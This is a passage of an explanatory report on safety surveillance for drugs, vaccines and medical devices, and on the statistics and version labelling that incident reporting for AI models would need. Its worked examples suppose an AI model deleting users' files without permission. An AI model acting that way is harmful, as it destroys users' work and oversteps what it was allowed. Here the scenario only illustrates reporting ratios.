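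Case reports, which are accounts of one or a few patients, were the best evidence behind 71% of these withdrawals. The share fell from 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched from 2000 to 2008, though the last figure covers only 26 drugs. Reports still matter a lot for smaller decisions. The FDA describes individual patients' adverse events as the most common source of safety updates to drug labels. Of 413 potential signals from FAERS that the agency had resolved, 322 led to action, almost always a label change. Regulators often have to decide before good studies exist. Relevant published research existed for 57 of the resolved signals from 2014 and 2015, but it supported the agency's action in only 17 cases.

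### Rare reactions and common illnesses

Even a reporting rate of 4% can be enough to show that a drug may cause a disease like toxic epidermal necrolysis. The disease affects about one person in a million each year, and drugs cause most cases, so two or three reports about the same new drug are already suspicious. Reyes, Kortepeter and Muñoz of the FDA describe reports as particularly vital for detecting serious skin reactions.

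Guillain-Barré syndrome is somewhat more common, at one or two cases per 100,000 people a year. By July 2021, Americans had received about 12.5 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine, and VAERS had about 100 preliminary reports of the syndrome. That many people would normally have 14 to 29 cases in the six weeks after vaccination. The reports already exceeded that range, so under-reporting could only have made the problem look smaller than it was. The FDA added a warning that month, less than five months after authorising the vaccine.

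Safety reporting can miss the harm when a drug makes a common illness more common. Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, raised the risk of heart attacks. The FDA approved it in May 1999, and more than 80 million people took it. Many of them had arthritis and were at an age when heart attacks are frequent, so a doctor whose patient had a heart attack had little reason to suspect the painkiller.

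Randomised trials revealed that rofecoxib increased the risk of heart attacks. In 2000 Merck published VIGOR, a trial of about 8,000 patients designed mainly to study damage to the stomach. Heart attacks were about four times as common with rofecoxib as with naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, and VIGOR couldn't show whether this was true because it had no placebo group. A later trial, APPROVe, compared rofecoxib with a placebo in about 2,600 people who had had bowel polyps. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patients a year with rofecoxib and 0.78 with the placebo. In the published results, the difference appeared only after about 18 months, three times the length of a typical pivotal trial. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, more than five years after its approval.

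The APPROVe rates also show why spontaneous reports were of so little use. If a million similar patients took rofecoxib for a year, about 15,000 would have one of these events, compared with 7,800 on a placebo. If doctors reported 1% of the events, the FDA would receive 150 reports instead of 78. But it would also receive about 150 if the drug were harmless and doctors reported 2%, and nobody knows the reporting rate that precisely.

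### New products and publicity

Doctors are more inclined to report reactions to new drugs. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey that put the probability of reporting a serious, unknown reaction at 81% for a new drug and 73% for an established one. Both figures are far above the rates researchers have usually measured, so they probably reflect good intentions rather than actual behaviour, but the difference between them is plausible. In the 1980s J. C. P. Weber described how British reports about several anti-inflammatory drugs rose for about two years after launch and then declined, a pattern that became known as the Weber effect. A later study of 62 drugs approved in the US from 2006 to 2010 did not find the effect for most of them. Still, complaints about a product can drop because people have become used to it.

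Publicity can greatly increase the number of reports. In 2007 the maker of Eltroxin, a thyroid drug, changed the drug's inactive ingredients in New Zealand but kept the active ingredient the same. The country's monitoring centre had received 14 reports about the drug in the previous 30 years. Amid heavy media coverage, it received more than 1,400 in the next 18 months.

Official encouragement also seems to increase reporting. VAERS captured 76% of anaphylaxis cases after the 2009 swine flu vaccine, when health authorities were urging doctors to report, and 13% after ordinary flu vaccines. Miller and colleagues suggest that the campaign may explain the high figure. If so, reports of a reaction can become nearly six times as frequent with no change in how often it happens. Regulators have to allow for this when they compare two products, or the same product in different years, and disproportionality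 analysis cannot fully correct for it. Complaints about a much-discussed new AI model would be hard to compare with complaints about an old one for the same reason.

### Searching health records

Active surveillance means looking for harms in records that hospitals and insurers already keep, without waiting for anyone to report them. In 2007, three years after Vioxx was withdrawn, Congress told the FDA to build a system for this, which became Sentinel. The FDA sends queries to insurers and health systems, which run them on their own data and return summary results. The records include patients who took a drug and came to no harm, so the FDA can calculate how often a harm occurs and compare that with the rate for another drug. The FDA uses Sentinel alongside spontaneous reports, and *Interplay of Adverse Events, Spontaneous Reporting, and Longitudinal Electronic Health Records* (Maro, 2025)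 presents such databases as a complement to them.

Sentinel has been useful for checking alarms. After the FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010, it received many reports of serious bleeding. Sentinel's pilot version found that bleeding was no more common in new users of dabigatran than in new users of warfarin, the older alternative. Doctors had less reason to report bleeding from warfarin because its risks were already well known. This first comparison was crude, and a larger FDA study of Medicare patients in 2014 found more stomach and bowel bleeding with dabigatran than with warfarin, but less bleeding in the brain.

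The pilot also measured a risk that a large trial had missed. The trial, of about 70,000 infants, had found no sign that the rotavirus vaccine RotaTeq caused intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel. Records of far more infants showed about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 first doses. At that rate, the half of the infants in the trial who received the vaccine would have had about 0.5 extra cases.

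Active surveillance has been less successful at finding harms first. Of 76 resolved signals from the 2014 and 2015 FAERS lists, only four had a relevant Sentinel assessment, although the full Sentinel system did not yet exist. For Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, spontaneous reports prompted the warning. Miller and colleagues then used linked records to calculate a rate of about 32 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome per 100,000 person-years in the three weeks after vaccination, compared with about one after the mRNA vaccines.

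Health records contain little about drugs that people buy without a prescription, or about symptoms too mild to take to a doctor. Patients who receive a new drug may be sicker than those who stay on an old one, which can make a safe drug look harmful. And analysts can search only for what doctors have coded. Mittmann and colleagues searched Canadian hospital records for toxic epidermal necrolysis, found 4,349 admissions under the relevant code, and estimated that only 15.5% were cases of the disease.

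## What medical device reporting adds

Health records are even less useful for medical devices. An insurance claim usually records that a patient had an artificial hip fitted, but not which model. Outsiders therefore depend heavily on reports, and in the United States manufacturers submit nearly all of these. Device reporting provides some of the best evidence of how well companies report problems with their own products when the law requires it.

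### Why devices are closer to AI models

A drug usually keeps the same active ingredient while it is on sale, but device makers often change their products. A pump gets new software or an implant gets a new coating, and hospitals keep using the old version alongside the new one. Between September 2019 and the end of 2022, manufacturers sent the FDA reports on 88,448 different devices, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*.

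The harm a device does also depends on the person using it. A pump that works properly can deliver a fatal dose if a nurse enters the wrong rate, and investigators may disagree about whether to blame the nurse or a confusing screen. AI models pose the same problem because their behaviour depends on what users ask for and on the software customers build around them.

Device makers often have the best data on failures too. Customers send broken devices back to them, and their technicians keep service records for thousands of hospitals, while each hospital sees only its own patients. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* reports that manufacturers had evaluated the device in about 37% of events reported from 2015 to 2019.

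### Who has to report

A manufacturer must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that one of its devices may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so. The most urgent cases have a deadline of five working days. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Doctors and patients can report if they wish.

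The FDA publishes the reports, with names and trade secrets removed, in its MAUDE database (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The agency receives more than two million reports a year (FDA, *MDR Data Files*), over 95% of them from manufacturers (Schneider 2025, *Study: Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). Health workers submit few reports themselves. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of several thousand health workers and found that about 45% had come across a harm from a device, but only 17% had ever reported one.

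The FDA plans to move MAUDE's reports into its new combined platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, alongside the drug reports. It planned to replace MAUDE by the end of May 2026, but the move seems to have been delayed. In July the agency's download page still described the transfer as upcoming, and The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026), published in August, still used MAUDE. The new platform does not change what companies must report, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), though it should make old reports easier to search and compare.

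### Late reports

In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) compared the date each manufacturer said it learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report. Of 4.4 million reports, 71% arrived within 30 days and 13.6% arrived late. Two thirds of the late reports took more than 180 days. The press release gave a higher figure of over 1.2 million reports not submitted on time, but more than half of those had missing or invalid dates, so nobody can tell whether they were late.

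Companies filed about 7% of death reports (1,004) provably late, compared with 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those about the riskiest class of devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those about the safest class.

Everhart and colleagues could not tell why companies reported late. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, which suggests that the cause lies in how particular companies handle their data. BD, which makes infusion pumps, had many late reports. It told MedTech Dive that it had not delayed any customer complaints, but that after an inspection in March 2020 it had reviewed two million service records dating from 2018 and found events it should have reported.

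If BD's account is right, the company had evidence of these events for up to two years without recognising it. An AI developer with billions of stored conversations could easily be in the same position. Requiring a company to report the harms it knows about does little about harms in records it hasn't read, unless someone also checks whether the company is looking for them.

### Deaths in the wrong category

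The manufacturer also chooses whether to file an event as a death, an injury or a malfunction. Lalani and colleagues (2021) searched almost thirty years of MAUDE reports for those that manufacturers and others had filed outside the death category but whose text contained phrases such as "patient died". They then read a sample by hand to see how often the patient had died. They estimated that about 17% of deaths were in the wrong category, according to AHRQ's *Reporting of death in US Food and Drug Administration medical device adverse*. Becker's Hospital Review's *23% of medical device deaths not labeled as deaths* puts the number of misfiled reports at 31,552. The 23% in its headline is the share of reports found by the search that involved a death, not the share of all deaths that were misfiled.

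The category matters because it can affect how soon anyone at the FDA reads the report. According to MD+DI (2016), former FDA analyst Madris Tomes said the agency reviewed reports of deaths first and could take weeks or months to reach those of injuries and malfunctions. The FDA replied that it does not rely on the category alone.

A manufacturer may honestly believe that a very sick patient would have died anyway, and so misfile the death as a malfunction. But it has a financial reason to believe this, and the FDA usually has only the manufacturer's account. Tomes has argued that doctors should have to report faulty devices directly to the FDA instead of going through the manufacturer, according to RAPS's *Study calls for proactive surveillance*. Lalani and colleagues could find the misfiled deaths only because the reports included a free-text description as well as a category.

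### Reports that the public could not see

From 1997 to 2019, the FDA let some manufacturers do roughly that. Under its Alternative Summary Reporting programme, exempt companies sent in quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual reports, and the spreadsheets did not appear in MAUDE, the public database. The best-known example is surgical staplers, which close tissue inside the body. According to Medical Technology's *Hidden figures*, MAUDE had 84 reports of stapler injuries and malfunctions in 2016, while nearly 10,000 incidents went into a database the public could not see. A surgeon searching MAUDE would have seen fewer than 1% of the stapler problems reported that year.

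After Kaiser Health News exposed the scale of this in 2019, the FDA closed the programme and released millions of old reports. It kept a separate scheme that lets companies summarise less serious malfunctions, but Medical Device Developments' *Learn from failure* notes that those summaries are public and cannot include deaths or serious injuries.

Other summary reporting continued. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, describes a study in The BMJ which found that the FDA kept granting exemptions without publishing them, and that companies increasingly used summaries. In 57% of the summary reports, the company identified no problem with the device or its use. In 11%, it wrongly stated that the report covered a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

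The stapler companies had told the regulator, but the surgeons choosing a stapler and the researchers who might have noticed a pattern did not know. This was a different failure from late or misfiled reports. Confidential incident reports from AI developers to a government could leave users equally uninformed.

### Metal-on-metal hips

Even prompt, accurate and public reports can't establish how often a device causes harm without a count of how often it is used. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* examined 6,915 MAUDE reports about four systems that treat irregular heartbeats with electrical pulses. One of them, Farapulse, accounted for 63% of the reports and 140 of the 173 deaths. MAUDE doesn't record how many procedures doctors performed with each system, so Farapulse could be the most dangerous or just the most widely used. *Real-World Medical Device Reports of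 SpaceOAR Hydrogel Spacer* used the manufacturer's sales figures to get round this problem.

A joint registry counts how many of each implant surgeons have fitted, without relying on the manufacturer. Hospitals send it a record of each hip or knee replacement, including the exact implant, and report any later operation to replace that implant. The registry can then calculate what share of each model has failed after any number of years. Australia's registry became national in 2002, and England and Wales started one in 2003.

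That year DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, began selling a hip implant called the ASR outside the United States. Most artificial hips have a metal or ceramic ball that turns in a plastic socket, but the ASR's ball and socket were both metal, which its designers expected to wear more slowly. The FDA cleared a version for American patients in 2005 without requiring a clinical trial, because it judged the design similar enough to older products. Surgeons eventually implanted ASR hips in about 93,000 people worldwide.

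In some of these patients, the metal surfaces shed particles of cobalt and chromium that inflamed and destroyed the surrounding tissue and bone. An individual surgeon could not easily tell that the implant was at fault, because any artificial hip can hurt or work loose. A surgeon with two or three failures might blame the patient's bone or the angle of the socket. DePuy also pointed to surgical technique.

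In 2007, Australia's registry identified an unusually high revision rate for the ASR hip. DePuy stopped selling it there in December 2009 and recalled it worldwide in August 2010, after the registry for England and Wales had found that 12% to 13% of ASR hips needed revision within five years. DePuy's own internal analysis from 2011, which came out in court two years later, estimated that nearly 40% would fail within five years.

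In a 2012 Lancet paper, Smith and colleagues then looked at metal-on-metal hips in general, using the registry for England and Wales to compare implants across about 400,000 operations. Among younger women, the five-year revision rate was 6.1% for one common size of metal-on-metal hip and 1.6% for a standard metal-on-plastic hip.

With a complete list of operations, a failure rate like the ASR's shows up in surprisingly few patients. If 3% of ordinary hip implants need revision within five years, the chance of 12 or more revisions among 100 such patients is less than one in 10,000. Without a registry, if surgeons reported 5% of revisions, a thousand ASR patients with a 12% revision rate would produce six reports in five years. Readers of those reports couldn't tell whether 200 patients had received the implant or 20,000.

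Registries also have limits. The Australian warning came four years after the ASR's launch, partly because the hips needed time to fail, and the worldwide recall came three years after that. A registry misses patients who are in pain but never have another operation. It works best for products that doctors implant once and that fail in an obvious way. The 46 active European registries that Redberg (2025) discusses cover hips, knees, heart valves and the stents that hold arteries open. An AI developer's logs, like a registry's list of operations, are a nearly complete list of uses, but they seldom contain the equivalent of a revision. For example, a log may include all of a chatbot's medical advice without recording whether the user followed it and came to harm.

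### Devices that contain AI

Medical devices that use AI are the closest match, and doctors learn little about them from testing before sale. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, counted the devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025, many of which analyse scans. Only three had been studied for outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or readmissions to hospital.

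Reports after sale are scarce too. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found 215 reports about standalone medical software among 5.1 million MAUDE reports from 2015 to 2019, or about one in 24,000. Less of this software was in use then, but the low number probably also means that people rarely report its mistakes.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI-enabled devices up to August 2024. Only 52 had any report in MAUDE. Companies had recalled 43, half of them within about 15 months of authorisation, and 22 of those 43 had no report in MAUDE and no safety notice in 18 European countries. The researchers searched by product and company name, so they may have missed some reports, but on these figures anyone relying on the databases would have had no warning of about half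 the recalls. The reports that did exist were informative, since companies had recalled 8 of the 16 devices that appeared in both MAUDE and the European notices, but under 3% of those that appeared in neither.

The reports often contain too little detail about the AI. Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 MAUDE reports about AI-enabled devices and judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 of them. Another 148 contained too little information to tell. Babic and colleagues (2025) examined the reports on about 950 such devices and concluded that the existing system cannot properly assess their safety.

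Part of the problem is that the FDA designed its forms for physical objects. The public records have fields for the lot number, the expiry date and whether the customer returned the device, but no separate field for the software version. The standard codes for what went wrong are also better suited to physical objects. In FDA data for June to October 2026, companies and others used the code "Computer Software Problem" about 10,000 times and the code for having found no appropriate code about 13,000 times. If an AI system overlooks a tumour, the nearest match may be the code for incorrect results or readings, which appeared about 250,000 times and also covers errors by devices without AI.

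When software misses a tumour, there may be no report. The software has not crashed, and the radiologist who relied on it may not learn of the mistake until the patient returns a year later with advanced cancer. Even then, the radiologist may assume that the tumour was too small to see on the earlier scan. If the software misses more tumours on images from one make of scanner, no single case will reveal the pattern. Somebody would have to compare results across many hospitals, and by then the company may have updated the software several times.

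## How statistics find a pattern in reports

If reports from many hospitals or users go into one database, a computer can make part of this comparison. The usual method is disproportionality analysis, which compares how often an event appears in reports about one product with how often it appears in reports about all others. Regulators can apply it to databases like FAERS because it doesn't require knowing how many people used each product. The same arithmetic would work on complaints about AI models.

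### From a table to a ratio

In this invented example, a public database holds 19,200 complaints about AI models. Of these, 1,200 are about one model, including 24 about it deleting files without permission. The other 18,000 are about other models, including 60 about the same behaviour.

| | Deleted files | Any other complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model | a = 24 | b = 1,176 | 1,200 |
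| All other models | c = 60 | d = 17,940 | 18,000 |
| Total | 84 | 19,116 | 19,200 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the share of this model's reports that describe the event, divided by the same share for all other models:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = 2% ÷ 0.33% = 6.0

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a × d) / (b × c) = (24 × 17,940) / (1,176 × 60) = 6.1

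The two are nearly equal when the event makes up a small part of all reports. The 95% confidence interval for the ROR comes from taking its natural logarithm, adding and subtracting 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), and converting back. Here the interval runs from 3.8 to 9.8. Its width depends almost entirely on the two small counts, 24 and 60, rather than on the thousands of other complaints.

The information component (IC) starts from an expected count. Deletions make up 84 of the 19,200 reports, so if this model were typical, its 1,200 reports would include 1,200 × 84 / 19,200 = 5.25 of them. The IC compares the observed count with the expected one on a scale where zero means they are equal and each extra point means a doubling:

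IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)] = log₂(24.5 / 5.75) = 2.1

Some versions of the formula leave out the added halves, which gives 2.2 here. The halves matter much more when there are few reports. Suppose the database has a single report of a model insulting a user's religion, and the expected count is 0.05. The observed count is 20 times the expected one, but this could easily be a fluke. A hundred reports against an expected five give the same ratio and are much better evidence. Adding a half to each count cuts the first ratio to 2.7 and the second only to 18. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls estimates based on few reports towards the value that means no association. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of diabetes drugs, also gives a formula for the lower end of the IC's 95% interval, which is the IC minus 3.3/√(observed + 0.5) and minus 2/(observed + 0.5)^1.5.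 The lower end is 1.4 for the deletions and −2.3 for the single insult.

The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) also shrinks estimates, but it takes the amount of shrinkage from the database itself. A program divides the observed count by the expected count for every pair of product and event, then fits a curve to the spread of these ratios. The curve is the starting assumption about each pair. If most ratios in the database are close to 1, a ratio of 20 from one report is probably chance, and the program moves it most of the way back toward 1. A ratio based on hundreds of reports hardly moves. The EBGM is the geometric mean of the values that remain plausible for a pair, weighted by their plausibility. A single table is not enough to calculate it, but for the deletions it would probably be a little below 24 / 5.25, or 4.6. As *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism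 disorders* warns, the sizes of the different measures are not directly comparable, so an EBGM of 4.5 is not a weaker result than a PRR of 6.0.

Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) list the most common threshold for each measure in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*. For the PRR and ROR, the lower end of the 95% interval must be above 1 and there must be at least three reports, or sometimes five. For the IC, the lower end must be above zero. For the EBGM, the lower end of a 90% interval must be at least 2. The invented deletions easily pass the tests for the PRR, ROR and IC.

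Cutroneo and colleagues call a pattern that passes a threshold a "signal of disproportionate reporting". They keep the word "signal" for a pattern that still suggests a new harm after people have examined it. To examine one, they would check whether the reaction is already on the drug's label, and read the reports to see whether the timing makes sense and whether the patients have anything else in common.

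### Why a high ratio is not a high risk

Suppose a newspaper runs a story about the model deleting a user's family photographs. The model deletes files no more often than before, but some users now report deletions they would previously have ignored, and the 24 reports become 48. The model's total rises to 1,224, so the PRR rises to (48 / 1,224) ÷ (60 / 18,000), or about 11.8. Publicity had this kind of effect on reports about Eltroxin in New Zealand. But if the story had doubled complaints of every kind about the model, 48 of its 2,400 reports would concern deletions, and the PRR would still be 6.0.

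In the detection formula, the expected number of deletion reports is n × p × r, where n is the number of uses, p is the fraction of uses with a deletion, and r is the chance that a deletion is reported. If q and s are the corresponding fraction and chance for all other problems, then a is about n × p × r and b is about n × q × s, so a/b is about (p × r) / (q × s). The number of uses cancels out, and so does any change that multiplies r and s equally. The ROR divides this fraction by the corresponding fraction for the other models. It equals the true ratio of deletion rates only if other problems are equally common in both groups and users are as ready to report deletions, compared with other problems, in one group as in the other.

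A developer could therefore make its model look worse by fixing faults other than deletions. If it fixed half of them, the 1,176 other complaints might fall to 588, and the PRR for deletions would rise to 11.8 with no increase in deletions.

The ratio also can't show which model is safer to use. Suppose people gave this model 100 million tasks and gave all the other models together another 100 million. This model would have 0.24 reported deletions per million tasks and the others 0.60. Its PRR is still 6.0 because the others attract far more complaints about everything else. Drug researchers make this mistake often enough that it has a mocking name, "pharmacovigilance syndrome", which Cutroneo and colleagues cite for papers that use these ratios to estimate how common a reaction is or to rank drugs by safety.

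What people use a product for can also produce a high ratio. If the model is mainly a coding tool, its users let it handle files, while users of a companion chatbot do not. Suppose 3,000 of the other 18,000 reports concern coding tools, and these include 54 of the 60 deletions. Compared with other coding tools alone, the model's PRR is only 1.1. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Hammad, Naylor and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case. Early analyses linked SGLT2 inhibitors, a group of diabetes drugs, to sudden kidney damage. The link disappeared when researchers compared the drugs with suitable alternatives, and later studies suggested that they may even protect the kidneys.

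Grundmark, Holmberg and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions*, tried the same remedy on four drugs for prostate disease and diabetes. When they compared each drug only with others for similar conditions, up to 63% of the false flags caused by the disease disappeared. But when they compared metformin only with drugs of its own chemical class, none of its known reactions were flagged. A fault shared by a whole group can't stand out within it, so comparing an AI model only with its developer's other models could hide a serious problem.

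Masking occurs when reports about one product hide a problem with another. Suppose a rival coding tool becomes notorious for deleting files and attracts 1,000 reports, 600 of them about deletions. Deletions now make up 3.5% of the reports about other models instead of 0.33%, and the first model's PRR falls from 6.0 to 0.6. The first model still deletes as many files as before, but the database no longer flags it. Analysts can remove the notorious product and recalculate if they know to look for it. Restricting the comparison also helped Grundmark and colleagues find a few known reactions that the full database had masked.

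Duplicates usually have the opposite effect. A patient, a doctor and a manufacturer may each report the same reaction. Similarly, a user whose files have disappeared might complain to the developer, a public database and an employer, who also files a report. If the 24 deletion reports described eight events, each reported three times, the corrected PRR would be 2.0, and the lower end of its interval would be just under 1, too low to count as a flag. For a rare event, three reports of one incident are enough to meet the usual minimum of three. Duplicates are harder to find when reports are anonymous or describe the same event in different words.

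### How often the flags are right

PROTECT, a European research project on drug safety, tested 15 ways of raising flags on reports about 220 products. It used seven databases, four of them belonging to drug companies. No measure was clearly better than the others, but the threshold mattered. With any measure, a lower threshold caught more known reactions but raised more false alarms. Flags also became less accurate the longer a product had been on sale. In 2016 the European Medicines Agency used the findings to change how it screens reports about more than 1,500 substances. Kurz (2017), in *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*, reports that early results showed fewer false alarms and more confirmed signals.

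An accurate flag is more useful if it comes early. The European Medicines Agency's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) applied the PRR to old reports in EudraVigilance, the European Union's database. Between September 2003 and March 2007, 405 medically important reactions were added to the official product information for the 191 drugs studied. The PRR would have flagged 217 of these (54%) before regulators raised them by other means, on average about two and a half years earlier. It would have flagged another 79 later than regulators did, and the remaining 109 not at all during the study. The screening also produced 1,561 flags to assess, or about seven for each reaction caught early. The study included only reactions that people had eventually found, so it can't show how many real reactions both the PRR and the regulators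 missed.

In *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* (2021), Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues tested the ROR and the IC on 399 drug-event pairs, of which earlier research had classed 165 as real reactions and 234 as false. The events were heart attacks, bleeding in the digestive tract, and acute damage to the liver or kidneys. In their main analysis of VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of more than 21 million reports, the ROR missed 36% of the real reactions and wrongly flagged 7% of the false ones, and the IC's results were almost identical.

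The share of flags that are right depends partly on how many of the tested pairs are real. In this test, 41% were real and the false alarm rate was 7%. If only 1% of the pairs in a working database were real, the same error rates would give about 72 false flags and six true ones per 1,000 pairs, so about one flag in 12 would be right. In *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited*, Scholl, van Hunsel and colleagues (2019) found that at least 93% of the ROR's flags in a Dutch database matched reactions on the drug's label. But their figures imply that about nine in ten of the pairs they tested were on the label, so a program that flagged every pair would have been right almost as often.

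Analysts' choices also greatly affect the results. Khouri and colleagues repeated the analysis in seven ways, for example using only American reports, only serious cases or only reports from health professionals. For almost 60% of the pairs, some versions flagged the pair and others did not, so a researcher who wanted a particular answer could often get it. Comparing each drug only with similar ones had helped Grundmark and colleagues, but it made the results worse in this test, with the ROR missing 52% of the real reactions and flagging 17% of the false ones. This may be partly because Grundmark and colleagues chose their comparison groups by hand for each disease, while this test used a standard classification for every drug.

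Agreement between the seven analyses helped distinguish real reactions from false ones. A typical real reaction was flagged by five analyses, and a typical false one by none. The analysis that used only reports from a drug's first five years on sale missed 60% of real reactions, more than any other. This is a bad sign for AI, because developers often replace a model within a year or so, before many reports about it can accumulate.

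Complaints about AI models often appear on public forums, and there is some evidence from medicine on how well these methods work there. Kürzinger, Schück and colleagues (2018), in *Web-Based Signal Detection Using Medical Forums Data in France*, collected messages about an insulin, a sleeping pill and a multiple sclerosis drug. Their software picked out messages in which someone had taken the drug and seemed to describe a side effect. They compared the flags from these messages with those from VigiBase, using eight definitions of a flag. The forums reproduced 29% to 51% of VigiBase's flags. When VigiBase had no flag, the forums also had none 86% to 96% of the time.

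Under the most favourable definition, 12 of the 32 flags that appeared in both sources appeared first in the forums, one of them by more than ten years. But under every definition, at least half of the shared flags appeared first in VigiBase, and most of those concerned serious medical events, which tend to send people to a doctor. VigiBase's own flags are often wrong, so a forum flag that matches one may not reflect a real reaction. Several of the researchers worked for Sanofi, which makes all three drugs. Still, the results suggest forums are a useful addition to official reports but a poor substitute for them.

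### What AI reporting would need

To fill in the two-by-two table, someone has to decide which reports describe the same event. Drug regulators use MedDRA, a standard dictionary of medical terms, for this. One user might write that an AI model "wiped my project", another that it "ignored instructions", and a third that it "lost a week's work". Without a similar dictionary for AI, the people coding these reports might put them under different headings. If they spread the 24 deletion reports evenly over 12 headings, each would have two, which is below the usual minimum. Very broad headings would mix file deletions with crashes and slow replies. In the French forum study, the software sometimes recorded only "weight", which could mean weight gain or weight loss.

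A fixed list of behaviours can't include one that nobody has thought of, so reports also need a free-text description, which people can reread and recode when they add a category to the list. Language models could do much of this work, but they would need to code old and new reports in the same way, or a change in the coding could be mistaken for a change in the AI model that the reports describe.

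The second requirement is that each report can be traced to a specific model version. Suppose a faulty update is live for three weeks and attracts 100 reports, three of them about deleted files. Other versions with the same name have 1,100 reports, four of them about deletions. The faulty version has a PRR of about 9 on its own, which is enough for a flag. Combining all the versions lowers the PRR to 1.75 and puts the lower end of the interval below 1, so the fault is not flagged.

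Developers often make it hard for users to know which version they have. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine developers that sell access through a programming interface. All nine offered programmers dated or otherwise versioned names. But none of the seven that also ran a chatbot told its users which dated version was answering them, so the people with the least technical knowledge would be least able to identify a model in a report. Even programmers can be unsure which version they are using. For example, the name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models over 19 months.

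The model is also only part of what users encounter. A developer can change the model's standing instructions, its safety filters or the system that decides which model answers each request, without changing the name. Microsoft's Azure service, by default, adds content filters that OpenAI's models do not have when customers buy access directly from OpenAI. A complaint about a bizarre refusal might therefore concern the filter. To be useful, a version label would have to change whenever any of these parts did.

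*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (2026), an audit of 13 model developers and hosting companies, found that none published enough for an outsider to connect a safety evaluation to the system people were using. Reporting has a less strict requirement, since a two-by-two table needs only a label that reliably changes when the system does. Outsiders would largely have to trust the company to apply that label honestly, because *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that software tests cannot reliably detect when a company has substituted one model for another. Better labels are clearly possible. Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents, so any change produces a new code.

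The third requirement is exposure data, meaning the number of tasks people gave each version. Analysts could then calculate reported deletions per million tasks and avoid several of the problems with ratios, though they would still need to allow for under-reporting and publicity. They would also need the counts broken down by type of task, because a model that people use mostly for coding will delete more files than one they use mostly for conversation. Developers could publish monthly counts by version and broad type of task without revealing anyone's conversations, although they might consider the figures commercially sensitive.

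In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2026, first released in 2025), Dai, Raji and colleagues propose a system that would let people affected by a particular AI system report problems at any time. An administrator would combine the reports to describe how the AI system behaves, and certain results would lead to action, such as withdrawing an update. They knew of no such public system in mainstream use for AI. Existing AI incident databases mostly collect news stories about many different systems, so they support little more than rough counts.

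Dai and colleagues argue for combining reports partly by comparing two American systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends complaints about banks to the banks, which must answer each one. Dai and colleagues found no case in which patterns in those complaints had led to new enforcement or laws, although academics had found worrying patterns in them. VAERS is designed to find patterns across reports, and it has revealed several vaccine side effects. An AI company could similarly answer every complaint and still miss the patterns across them.

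Repeatedly checking many pairs of models and behaviours can produce false alarms. A database covering 50 models and 100 behaviours has 5,000 pairs. Even if all the models were equally safe, about 2.5% of the pairs, or 125, could pass the usual threshold for a ratio by chance, and checking again every week would add more. In a related proposal for detecting discrimination in bank lending, Dai and colleagues used a sequential test, which limits the total chance of a false alarm however often someone checks the data.

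Dai and colleagues also favour looking for harm in particular groups. Early reports linked Covid-19 vaccines to myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, but only later analysis showed that the risk was concentrated in younger men. They think that routine breakdowns of VAERS reports by age and sex could have shown this sooner. Hammad and colleagues are much more sceptical of such breakdowns, because groups differ in how often they see a doctor and which drugs they take, and small groups give unstable ratios. It would be reasonable to break AI reports down by language or type of task, but only to decide what to test next. Testing an AI model is much easier than testing a vaccine, because a developer can give the model the same task thousands of times in different languages.

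Who runs a reporting system affects the quality of the data and what happens afterwards. If users complain through a button in the app, the developer can automatically record which version they were using, and it can withdraw a faulty update the same day. But it could also ignore the results or keep them to itself. An outside body such as a regulator or charity could publish what it found, but it would know little beyond what the reports contained and couldn't change the model. Charities also run out of money, and Dai and colleagues mention one such tool for gig workers that no longer exists. An organisation that uses an AI product, such as a hospital, can question its own staff about each error and press the supplier for a correction, but it sees only its own cases. A regulator that received developers' monthly usage figures along with the public's reports would have most of what it needed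 to calculate rates, and could publish them without the developer's consent.

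## What users and outside researchers have found in released models

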